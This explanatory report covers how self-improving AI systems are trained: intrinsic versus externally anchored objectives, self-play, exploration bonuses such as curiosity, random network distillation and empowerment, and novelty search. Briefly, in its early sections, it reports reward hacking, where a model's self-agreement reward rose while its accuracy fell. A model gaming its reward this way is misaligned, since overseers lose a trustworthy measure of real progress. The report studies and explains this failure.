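# Intrinsic and externally anchored objectives in self-improving AI systems

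## What is the difference between an intrinsic and an externally anchored objective?

A self-improving AI system generates changes to itself and keeps some of them. It may change the weights of its underlying model or the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the scaffold. In either case, the system needs a signal that ranks its options, so that it can select which tasks to practise, which answers to reinforce, and whether to keep a new version of itself. The rule that produces this signal is the system's objective.

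An objective is intrinsic when it uses only the system's own states, data, predictions or answers. Novelty, curiosity and agreement among a model's own answers are the usual examples. An objective is externally anchored when it depends on a target or check that the system does not set, such as a calculator, a program executor, a proof checker or a fixed list of exam problems. Most working systems use both kinds, so identifying where the outside signal enters the process is usually more informative than classifying the whole system as one or the other.

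### Reinforcement learning, curricula and self-play

Most of these systems use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. The learner follows a policy, a rule that links situations to actions. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is the text it produces, and the policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible replies. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the component that issues the score, or reward signal, a critic. Training shifts the policy toward actions that bring more reward. The theory treats the reward as given and allows it to be any bounded function of the situation, whether it reflects a game score or the learner's own surprise.

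In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems whose answers a procedure can check, and typically receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) credits this method with much of the progress of the 2025 generation of reasoning models.

The group-relative update is a common way to turn such rewards into training steps. The model attempts one problem several times, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then makes attempts above the average more likely and attempts below it less likely. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of sixteen attempts. If every attempt earns the same reward, none is above or below the average, so the model learns nothing from problems it always solves or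 never solves.

The choice of problems therefore matters. A curriculum is the plan of what to practise and when. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) uses the word only for the collection of tasks and calls the changing plan over it a syllabus, but later papers often use "curriculum" for both. In self-play, the system supplies its own practice. This has long been familiar from closed games, where a program improves by playing against itself. With language models, self-play usually involves a proposer that writes problems and a solver that attempts them. The two are often a single model with different prompts, as in the experiments of Pu and colleagues. Both learn from reward, which the solver earns for its answers and the proposer earns for problems of suitable difficulty.

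Every reward is a proxy for something the designers want. Training can raise the reward without achieving that goal, which is called reward hacking. He and colleagues report a run in which a model's reward for agreeing with itself kept rising while its accuracy fell.

### The hidden-outside test

An objective is intrinsic if the system could still compute its signal without access to anything outside itself. Otherwise, it is externally anchored.

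The test needs a boundary between the system and what lies outside it. The system includes the model's weights, its prompts and memory, the observations it has already recorded, and the tasks and answers it has produced. Anything that the system's training and self-modification cannot alter is outside. A calculator is outside even when it runs on the same computer, because training does not change the result it returns for a given multiplication. If an agent could edit the calculator's code, the calculator would be part of the system and could no longer serve as an external anchor.

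An objective can be intrinsic even when a second model acts as examiner. *J-Zero* (2026) describes training a challenger, solver and judge from the same starting model, and concedes that this looks circular because it is unclear what new information about preferences could enter. Freezing the judge helps little, because training yields no further signal once the judge can no longer distinguish the solver's better answers from its worse ones. Such a judge is intrinsic even though it carries traces of the human writing on which the original model trained, because those traces are already in the model and nothing outside can now correct them.

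In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis make the main objection to any such line, which is that no hard and fast features distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic reward signals. They point out that all reward signals arise inside the agent, and that most mix internal with external information. The reward from food depends on hunger as well as the food, and a curiosity reward depends on external events as well as the agent's ability to predict them. They instead propose a continuum, ordered by how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to evolutionary success.

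They are right that the location of the computation cannot distinguish the two kinds of objective, but the hidden-outside test relies on what the number depends on instead. Curiosity is still an awkward case, because a robot's prediction error compares a forecast with what its camera then recorded, and the camera image came from the world. Here, recorded observations count as the system's own data. With the camera covered, the robot can still compute its error over everything it has seen, and it chose where to look. By contrast, a model's own answers, however many there are, cannot establish whether one of them is the right product of two numbers. The convention does hide a difference of degree, since the world constrains a curious robot far more than it constrains a model that uses only its own answers.

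### One problem under several signals

Suppose the proposer writes the problem 17 × 24 and the solver attempts it eight times. Five attempts give 398 and three give 408. The correct product is 408; 398 comes from computing 17 × 4 as 58 instead of 68.

| Signal | Reward for each 398 | Reward for each 408 | Group average | 398 relative to average | 408 relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
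| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 5/8 | +3/8 | −5/8 |
| Calculator | 0 | 1 | 3/8 | −3/8 | +5/8 |

From the same eight attempts, the vote makes the solver more likely to answer 398, while the calculator makes it more likely to answer 408. Pu and colleagues use a softer vote, in which each answer earns the share of the group that agrees with it. Here 398 would earn 5/8 and 408 would earn 3/8. The average is 17/32, so the solver would still become more likely to answer 398. If five of the eight attempts had been correct, the vote and the calculator would have rewarded the same attempts. The case for voting therefore depends on the most common answer usually being correct.

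A novelty score instead measures how different the problem is from those the system has met before, regardless of the answers. The score for 17 × 24 is high if the system has so far practised only addition, and low if it has already written 17 × 23 and 18 × 24 many times. If the answers were also scored for novelty, 408 would score higher, but only because it is the rarer of the two here.

The proposer's reward can depend on a problem's difficulty while carrying little information about correctness. One such reward is learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, the share of attempts that the grader marks correct. Here p is 3/8 with the calculator as grader and 5/8 with the majority vote, so learnability is 15/64 in both cases, close to the maximum of 1/4. The proposer would be equally encouraged to write more problems like this one whether the solver was learning the right product or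 the wrong one.

After training, someone could give the solver a fixed exam of, say, two hundred multiplications with known answers that were kept out of the practice pool. The exam, which might not include 17 × 24, measures whether practice improved the solver on problems someone else chose. If the vote has reinforced a faulty way of carrying digits, the exam score can fall while the solver's agreement with itself rises toward eight out of eight.

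### Four points where the outside can enter

An outside signal can enter a self-improvement loop when the system chooses tasks, accepts them for training, grades answers, or decides which version of itself to keep.

R-Zero, a self-play system for mathematics, uses an intrinsic objective to choose tasks. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), its proposer trains on the solver's uncertainty and a penalty for repetition. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses an externally anchored objective to choose tasks. It computes the gradient for each candidate problem, which is the direction in which training on that problem would push the solver's weights, and rewards the proposer when this direction is close to that of a reference set. In its coding experiments, the reference set is a fixed external set of problems with solutions, which are never included in the proposer's prompts.

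Systems that propose their own practice tasks often use an admission filter to decide which ones to keep. In Pu and colleagues' programming tasks, the solver must predict a program's output. The strict filter runs each proposed program twice and admits it only if it executes and returns the same output both times, while the loose filter admits any response that the software can parse. Even the strict filter does not check whether a task is worth practising, and it does not grade the solver. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) argues that such filters only select among tasks already proposed and give no guidance on what to propose, so the proposer often produces ill-posed problems or repeats templates.

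Grading is the most familiar place for an anchor. The anchor can be a program run, a proof assistant, the rules of a game in a simulator, or, for an integral, a numerical comparison at sampled points. Using an outside tool does not by itself make an objective externally anchored. Agent0, another self-play system, lets its solver call tools while it works but grades the results by majority vote, so the tools can improve an attempt without determining which attempt earns the reward.

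An objective can also be externally anchored through the decision about what to keep. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, discard each trial round of training unless the recent average gain on a set of real hard problems passes a threshold. A much older case is EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s, which rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues, following a criticism by Jürgen Schmidhuber, note that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. The fixed exam from the multiplication example is also part of the objective if researchers use it to pick the surviving version, but it is only a measurement if all they do is publish the score.

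A system can be intrinsic at one of these points and anchored at another. In one of Pu and colleagues' configurations, the solver earns reward for agreement, and the system measures each task's difficulty against the output that the proposer claimed for it. Only the admission filter uses the executor. Similarly, Barto, Singh and Lewis searched through 54,000 reward functions for a simulated agent in a small grid with two food boxes, and ranked the functions by how much food the agent ate over its lifetime. The search could therefore select a function that rewarded merely opening boxes, but it did so using a fitness count that the agent did not set.

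A system can use both kinds of objective, so a single label for the whole system can mislead. Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, writes and solves its own programming tasks. He and colleagues classify it as an external-reward method because program execution checks its answers. Sundaram and colleagues list it with systems that rely on intrinsic or proxy rewards, such as rewards for learnability. Both are right, because the first label describes how the system grades answers and the second describes how it chooses tasks.

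### What other authors mean by "intrinsic"

The term "intrinsic" comes from psychology, where it describes a person's reason for acting and has little to do with where information is located. In Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's review *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (2000), an intrinsically motivated person does something for the satisfaction of doing it, and an extrinsically motivated person does it for a separable outcome. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2008), in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, warn roboticists that "Intrinsic is not a synonym of internal." A child who does mathematics homework to escape punishment has an external, extrinsic motive. A child who does it to get a dream job years later has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic. Only a child who does it because they enjoy mathematics is intrinsically motivated.

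Oudeyer and Kaplan then give a definition that a programmer can use, which they take from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. A situation is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, regardless of what the information means. They sort the possible measures into three classes:

- Knowledge-based measures compare what the agent predicted with what happened. Novelty, information gain and progress in prediction belong here.
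- Competence-based measures compare goals that the agent set for itself with how far it reached them.
- Morphological measures look at relations among signals that arrive at the same time, such as how strongly several sensors vary together, without reference to what the agent has learned.

This definition and the hidden-outside test give different results for a robot that rewards itself for a full battery. Under the test, the reward is intrinsic because the gauge is part of the robot. Oudeyer and Kaplan would not call it intrinsic, because it depends on interpreting this particular reading as energy. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, adopt the same definition but describe an extrinsic reward as a static function that does not depend on the agent's previous experience. This description distinguishes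 a calculator from a novelty score, but it fits the morphological class poorly, because the measures in that class are typically fixed too. They also give the standard way to combine the two kinds of reward, which is to have the agent maximise a weighted sum of them.

He et al. use the words differently again, dividing methods of training without human labels by the source of the reward. Intrinsic rewards come from the model alone, either from its confidence in a reply or from agreement across several replies. External rewards come from existing text, which supplies continuations that the model did not write, or from procedures that check an answer with less effort than it takes to find one. An external reward therefore need not come from a human. This division closely matches the hidden-outside test, but its intrinsic rewards are nearly the opposite of those in the robotics literature. Curiosity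 draws an agent toward what it cannot yet predict, whereas a confidence reward draws a model toward what it already believes. The closest match in Oudeyer and Kaplan's scheme is a motivation for familiarity, which they accept as intrinsic while noting that it will typically not lead to exploration. Evidence that confidence rewards fail is therefore weak evidence against rewards for novelty or curiosity.

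In their survey, Ren and colleagues use "intrinsic" in another way, separating "intrinsic evaluative feedback" from "extrinsic exploratory experience". The extrinsic category includes interaction with simulated environments. In this report, such a simulator would count as an anchor only if the system had not produced it.

### Learning progress can be either

Learning progress, the change in a learner's error or success over time, can be either an intrinsic or an externally anchored objective. Graves and colleagues show this with two measures, both calculated as the error on a fresh example before a training step minus the error on it afterwards. The fresh example comes from the task the network has just practised in "self prediction gain", and from the final task that the designers care about in "target prediction gain". Researchers supplied all the tasks in these experiments, so even self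 prediction gain used outside material, although it needed no information about the overall goal. In a system that writes and grades its own tasks, self prediction gain would be wholly intrinsic, while target prediction gain would still require a target from outside.

In the multiplication example, training can raise the intrinsic score while lowering the externally anchored one. Suppose that after some training by majority vote, all eight attempts at 17 × 24 end in 398. Agreement has then risen from 5/8 to 1, while accuracy, as checked by the calculator, has fallen from 3/8 to 0.

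Measuring progress on the real target is not necessarily the better choice. Graves and colleagues found that target prediction gain tends to vary widely between samples. The measure also has a problem in principle, because a network cannot yet improve on the hard final task early in training. It therefore gives little signal when the learner would do best to practise something easier.

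## How are novelty, curiosity and learning progress measured?

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player crosses rooms full of traps to collect keys and jewels. A program that presses buttons at random earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). An agent learning by trial and error needs rewards to compare, so researchers add an intrinsic reward called an exploration bonus. The agent then maximises e + βi, where e is the reward from the game, i is the bonus and β is the bonus's weight. If the researchers remove e, the agent maximises only the bonus.

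All the bonuses below are intrinsic under the hidden-outside test. They differ in whether they pay for rarity, surprise, learning or control.

### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on N, the number of times the agent has taken a given action in a given state, meaning a given situation in the game:

i = 1/√N

A bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, is 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the fourth and 1/10 on the hundredth. The formula uses a square root because the margin of error on an average of N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is largest where the agent's estimates are least reliable. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that most theoretical guarantees about exploration rest on 1/√N.

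Counting fails on video screens, because hardly any exact image ever recurs and N is almost always zero. Bellemare and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They start from a density model, a program that assigns each screen a probability given the screens so far. Call this probability ρ before the model trains on a screen and ρ′ immediately afterwards. If the model behaved like a plain tally, ρ would be N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would be (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1), where N̂ is the implied count for this screen and n̂ is the implied total. Solving the two equations gives

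N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose that seeing a screen once more raises the probability the model assigns to it from 0.02 to 0.03. The pseudo-count is then 1.94, as if the model had already been trained on this screen about twice. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. The method is designed so that a screen the agent has never seen can also have a positive pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones.

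The result depends on how the density model learns. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) lists the assumptions, including that the model's learning rate must decay over time. Otherwise the hundredth sighting of a screen would change its probability about as much as the tenth, and familiar screens would keep looking new. Novelty search, a related method from evolutionary computing, scores an event by its distance from earlier events instead of counting.

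### Surprise as a reward

Another family of bonuses uses prediction error. The agent trains a forward model to predict the next state from the current state and the chosen action, and the bonus is the size of the model's error.

Predicting every pixel is a poor way to do this. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It cannot predict where each leaf will go, so its error stays high and it never loses interest, although the leaves have no bearing on anything it does. Their intrinsic curiosity module makes its predictions about a summary of the screen instead. A network φ turns each screen into a short list of numbers, called features, and trains on a side task: given two successive screens, work out which action the agent took between them. Leaves do not help with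 that task, so φ has no incentive to encode them. A second network predicts the features of the next screen, and the bonus is

i = (η/2) ‖φ̂(next screen) − φ(next screen)‖²

The curiosity reward is the squared distance between the predicted features φ̂ and the actual ones, multiplied by a scaling factor. Pathak and colleagues tested their curiosity module in a maze built from the game Doom, with white noise covering 40% of the agent's view. The agent with the module still got a perfect score. An agent that predicted pixels did much worse, although it had solved the same maze without the noise.

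Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave up predicting the future altogether. They fix a network f with random weights, which turns each screen x into a meaningless list of numbers. A second network f̂ trains to reproduce those numbers on the screens that the agent visits:

i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The second network can match the first only on screens similar to those it has trained on, so the error is low for familiar screens and high for new ones. If the second network learned to copy the first perfectly, the bonus would vanish everywhere, but Burda and colleagues found that ordinary training does not generalise that far. In their test on images of handwritten digits, the error on a rare digit fell only as examples of it accumulated.

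"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" justifies this design by identifying four causes of prediction error. The model may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may be too limited or lack necessary information, or training may have failed to find the best fit. Only the first indicates novelty. Random network distillation removes the second and third, because f always gives the same output for the same screen and f̂ can have the same architecture as f.

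### The noisy television

Randomness is the most damaging of those causes. If a curious agent is in a room with a television that shows static, nothing it learns will help it predict the next frame. Its prediction error stays high forever, so an agent that seeks out error will keep watching. A coin that it can toss repeatedly would have the same effect. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, describe this as confusing epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, with aleatoric uncertainty, which no amount of data can reduce.

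Suppose an agent can choose among three activities and has practised each for a while.

| Activity | Error before practice | Error after practice | Bonus for prediction error | Bonus for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Pure noise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

With prediction error as the bonus, the agent chooses the noise both before and after practising. Its error on the noise stays at 0.50 while its error on the learnable activity falls from 0.40 to 0.30, so the noise becomes relatively more attractive as the agent learns. With learning progress as the bonus, the agent chooses the learnable activity, because that is the only error in the table that falls.

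Counting does not solve the problem, since almost every frame of static is a new state. Random network distillation solves only part of it, because its target for each frame is fixed but the frames keep changing. Hou and colleagues list it among the methods that need massive amounts of data before they reliably filter out noise. The curiosity module ignores noise that the agent cannot influence, but it can still be distracted by noise that the agent can influence, such as static on a television it controls with a remote.

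Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this situation in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their agents had to find a goal in a nine-room maze that gave a reward only when they reached it. Agents without a curiosity bonus never found the goal, while agents with one typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, both with features like Pathak's and with random ones, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long enough runs.

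### Paying for what the agent learns

Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If the agent gives hypothesis h the probability w(h) before the observation and w′(h) after it, the gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

IG = Σ w′(h) log[w′(h)/w(h)]

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that a lever always turns on a lamp and that it never does. If the agent pulls the lever and the lamp lights up, it gains one bit of information, and a second pull gains nothing. Tosses of a coin that the agent already knows to be fair are unpredictable, but they don't change its beliefs, so the information gain is always zero.

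Information gain is usually too hard to calculate exactly for a complex model, but Bellemare and colleagues showed that visit counts can serve as a substitute. They proved that, for a suitable class of density models, information gain is never larger than 1/√N̂, where N̂ is the pseudo-count. A pseudo-count bonus therefore leads to at least as much exploration as an information-gain bonus.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes a more general version. The agent stores everything it has observed and keeps improving a program that compresses the record. Its reward is the number of bits that each improvement saves. If the old compressor needs 1,000 bits for the record and the new one needs 900 for the same record, the reward is 100. Schmidhuber calls the compressibility of data D, for a given observer at time t, its subjective beauty B, and defines interestingness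 as the rate at which beauty changes:

I(D, t) ∝ ∂B(D, t)/∂t

A dark room and white noise are both boring because neither offers further progress, since the room compresses almost completely at once and the noise never compresses. Schmidhuber extends the principle to science, music and jokes, largely by example. For instance, Newton's law of gravity counts as a discovery because a short formula compresses many observations of falling objects. Schmidhuber also assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, and notes that this ignores the possibility that curiosity does harm.

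Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, earned reward for prediction error. By 1991 he was arguing that such agents would get stuck on noise, and that the reward should instead track the predictor's improvement, or learning progress. In a 1997 version, two opposing modules proposed small programs and bet on their results, and running the program settled each bet. In this report's terms, that system's grading of answers was already externally anchored.

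Learning progress is the simplest measure in this family. If eₙ(A) is the agent's error on activity A at step n, the formula is

LP(A) = eₙ(A) − eₙ₊₁(A)

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Verena Hafner built a measure of learning progress into robots in the 2000s. Their robots divided the possible situations and movements into regions, kept a separate record of errors for each region, and favoured the region where the average error had recently fallen fastest. The averaging matters because a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of progress.

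### What learning progress costs

The table above gives exact errors, but an agent has to estimate them. Suppose its readings of the error on the noise activity scatter around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20. An average of four readings then has a standard error of 0.10, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.14, which is larger than the real progress of 0.10 on the learnable activity. About one time in four, the noise activity would appear to improve by 0.10 or more by chance. Averaging a hundred readings instead of four would cut the standard error of the difference to about 0.03, but it would require two hundred readings per activity.

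Averaging over many attempts also makes the measure lag behind the agent's actual progress. If the agent suddenly masters an activity, a comparison of its last hundred attempts with the hundred before will keep showing progress until two hundred attempts later, when both sets come after the change. The agent must also keep retesting activities it has abandoned, since they may have become learnable. The learnability score p(1 − p) avoids some of this testing because it needs only the current pass rate.

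For years these costs kept researchers with prediction error, even though they knew its weakness. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no computationally feasible way of measuring learning progress was known. Hou and colleagues offer one that uses two networks. The first is a forward model. The second, g, learns to predict how large the forward model's error was before its latest update. The bonus is

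i = g(o, a) − ε

where o is the current observation, a is the action, and ε is the logarithm of the updated model's squared error. The agent could simply keep the old model and compare the two errors directly, but Hou and colleagues prove that such a single comparison can be negative even when the agent has gained information. Averaging through g removes that problem, at least under their assumption that the noise is Gaussian and independent from one step to the next. In their experiments the method explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher in Atari games than the rival bonuses. They still describe robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

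### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much influence an agent has over what happens next, whether or not it is learning anything. For a state s, it is

E(s) = max I(S′; A | s)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is the state that follows, and I is their mutual information, which is how much can be learned about the action from the resulting state. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its action. For an agent choosing among four buttons, empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, if each button always opens a different door, and zero if they all open the same one.

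Empowerment is also zero if each button switches a television to a random channel, so it avoids the noisy-television problem. However, a remote control that reliably selects one of four channels provides 2 bits of empowerment, even after the agent has learned everything about it. An agent that maximised only empowerment could therefore stay beside a dependable set of switches indefinitely. Empowerment is also hard to compute, because the agent must know the probable result of every action in every state.

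### Games played for curiosity alone

The large curiosity study by Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, with prediction error as their only reward. The researchers hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, for instance, a reward of 1 for every moment of survival is enough to produce a high score. The researchers used the game score only to evaluate the agents.

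The curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games when it used features learned by Pathak's method, and in 70% when it used random features. It did worse than random play in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both sides of Pong, the rallies grew long enough to break the game's emulator.

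Random play is a weak baseline, and the researchers' explanation limits how far the result generalizes. Game designers arrange levels so that a player who keeps finding new things also makes progress. In Breakout, hitting more bricks creates less predictable patterns, and losing the last life brings back the familiar opening wall, so a curious agent avoids losing. The objective was intrinsic, but people had built a curriculum into the environment. A system that generates its own tasks has no designer to link novelty to progress unless someone takes on that role.

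Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of whether a bonus could help an agent reach a distant goal. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues' pseudo-count agent learned to pass through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points. Two years later, Burda and colleagues tested random network distillation on six games in which rewards are hard to find. Each agent also received the game score, and training used about two billion frames.

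| Game | No bonus | Forward-model error | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The score of 400 for forward-model error in Montezuma's Revenge resulted from an unplanned case of the noisy-television problem. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, the researchers made the game repeat the previous action at random. An agent at the edge of a room could not predict whether its next step would take it through the door, and the agent rewarded for forward-model error ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

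Burda and colleagues also ran random network distillation without the game score, and one such agent explored 21 rooms. The agents that received both rewards often found 22 rooms but rarely finished the level. Finishing requires the player to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier doors that give an immediate reward. The bonus encouraged the agent to try whatever was nearby and new, but not to save keys for later.

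Other researchers got past the obstacle with a recording of successful play. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, the agent starts each attempt from a chosen point in the recording, which removes most of the need to explore. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, using a novelty bonus based partly on random network distillation. The Montezuma's Revenge agent in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) still gets its exploration bonus from that technique. Outside games, Agarwal (2026) reports in *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers* that a virtual robot at the Japanese research institute OIST learned language twice as fast once researchers gave it curiosity.

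### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

These measures began partly as theories of human curiosity. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares people and agents directly in Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game in which players gather food and materials, make tools and fight monsters. Twenty-six children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults played for up to 20 minutes, with no stated goal and no visible score. The researchers measured exploration by how much of the map players covered and how many milestones they reached, such as making a pickaxe.

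They trained 13 agents for each of three rewards, over a million steps per agent. One reward was based on entropy, one on information gain, with random network distillation as its novelty measure, and one paid directly for milestones. Then they scored everyone's play on three quantities:

- Entropy, −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the share of time spent in state s. It is high when a player divides the time evenly among many states.
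- Information gain, approximated by the growth of log(1 + N) for each combination of state and action, so that repeats count for less and less.
- Empowerment, as defined above, estimated from the results of each player's own actions and added up over all states.

Adults explored further than both kinds of intrinsically motivated agent on every measure. The information-gain agents did about as well as the children except in covering the map, and the entropy agents did worse. The people already had experience with trees and axes, while the agents started from nothing but had far more practice in the game. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the study, reports that agents matched human performance only after more than 100 times as many interactions with the game.

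Adults' progress through the milestones rose with entropy, empowerment and information gain. Children's progress also rose with entropy and empowerment but was less strongly linked to information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children try as many things as adults do but choose actions that are less likely to work. The link between information gain and adults' progress is tentative, since the preprint found no significant link in either group. Entropy climbed quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment grew steadily, so the researchers propose rewarding variety early in exploration and control later.

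The agents trained to increase entropy ended with lower entropy than the other trained agents, probably because the researchers measured it over a short description of each state, mainly what the player was facing and carrying, while the agents' reward used a much more detailed view. Much of the variety the agents found was probably meaningless. The same formula can therefore reward different behaviour depending on how the system describes its states.

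The evidence for empowerment is suggestive but weaker than the correlations alone suggest. Lidayan and colleagues summed empowerment over all the states a player had experienced, and milestones such as getting a pickaxe let a player do more things. Reaching more milestones would therefore raise the total even if the player wasn't seeking control. A direct test would train agents to maximise empowerment and measure how far they explored. They did not do this because computing empowerment at that scale was too demanding.

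## Why would a search without a target ever reach the target sooner?

Rewarding novelty can help even when researchers know exactly what their goal is and can measure how close a search is to it, because following that measure can lead the search into a dead end. This problem is called deception. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates it with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. The fingers have to move closer together before they can come apart, so a search that kept only the moves that widened the gap between them would never free them.

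### A maze with dead ends near the goal

Lehman and Stanley's main test used a simulated robot in a two-dimensional maze. A small neural network steered the robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that showed the rough direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm improved the network by keeping a population of 250 networks, testing them in the maze, and making randomly altered copies of those with the highest scores.

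The researchers compared ways of scoring the robots and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The obvious score is how close a robot is to the goal when its time runs out. However, the hard maze has dead ends that lead toward the goal. A robot in one of them scores better than a robot that has started down the real route, so the algorithm tends to discard the robot on the real route before its descendants can get any further.

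Novelty search scores each robot by how much its behaviour differs from what the search has already produced:

1. Describe the robot's behaviour in numbers. In the maze, these are the coordinates of the place where it stopped.
2. Compare the description with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots. The novelty score is the average distance to the k nearest neighbours μ₁ to μₖ, which is ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ).
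3. If the score exceeds a threshold, add the robot to the archive permanently, so that the search gains little by going back to the same place later.
4. Copy and alter the networks with the highest novelty scores, and repeat until a robot reaches the goal.

Suppose most of the population is stuck in a dead end 10 units from the goal. One new robot stops 9 units from the goal, and its three nearest neighbours are 1, 2 and 3 units away. Another gets out of the dead end and stops 60 units from the goal, with its three nearest neighbours 40, 45 and 50 units away. The first robot scores better on closeness to the goal, but the second scores higher on novelty because its average distance to those neighbours is 45 units, compared with 2 for the first.

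In 39 of 40 runs in the hard maze, novelty search found a robot that reached the goal, after about 35,000 tests on average. Selection for closeness to the goal succeeded in only 3 of 40 runs, although each run could last 250,000 tests. That was no better than selection by random scores, which succeeded in 4 of 40. In an easier maze, novelty search and selection for closeness always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many tests.

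Lehman and Stanley also compared the two methods on getting a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs with each method, the robots from novelty search walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 simulated seconds, and those selected for distance walked 2.88 metres. A robot that falls forward covers some distance at once, so selection for distance can get stuck on robots that fall. Under novelty search, a robot gains little by falling in a way that is already in the archive, so eventually the easiest way to do something new is to stay upright.

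Novelty search ignores the goal when it chooses which networks to copy, but it still checks every robot against the goal to know when to stop. In this report's terms, it uses an intrinsic objective to choose what to try next and an externally anchored one to choose what to keep as the answer. Novelty search also doesn't reward improving a solution once it has found one, so Lehman and Stanley suggest using its best results as starting points for an ordinary search for the objective.

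### What counts as different

The researchers also influenced the search by choosing how to describe behaviour. They recorded where the robot stopped because the task was to reach a place. If they had recorded how often it turned left, the search would have produced robots with many different turning habits and perhaps none that reached the goal. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) also makes novelty depend on the observer, defining an open-ended process as one that keeps producing things an observer considers novel.

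Lehman and Stanley varied the description to see how much it mattered:

| Change | Result with novelty search |
|---|---|
| Record the robot's position at 200 moments (400 numbers) | No significant loss of performance |
| Record only which of 16 squares the robot stopped in | About three times slower, but still reliable |
| Record only the distance to the goal | Solved in 11 of 40 runs |
| Keep the usual description but remove two outer walls | Solved in 5 of 100 runs |

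Distance to the goal is a poor description because robots on opposite sides of the goal can be the same distance away. A robot on the real route can therefore have the same description as one in a dead end, which gives the search no basis for keeping it. The 16 squares lose far more detail, but they still distinguish one part of the maze from another.

The first and last rows suggest that the length of the description matters less than how easily a robot can do something new. With the outer walls in place, a robot soon runs out of new places to stop unless it learns to get around obstacles. With two walls gone, it can leave the maze and stop somewhere new every time by veering slightly, without learning anything about corridors. Selection for closeness to the goal did no better in the open maze, with 2 successes in 100 runs.

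The algorithm also contributed to the 400-number result, because it starts with small networks and enlarges them gradually. Lehman and Stanley think this leads the search through simple behaviours before chaotic ones. The result does not justify using long descriptions in general, since Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, report that novelty search works poorly when the space of possible behaviours is very large. A system that writes its own multiplication problems resembles the robot in the open maze, because it can always change a digit and get a problem it has not seen before.

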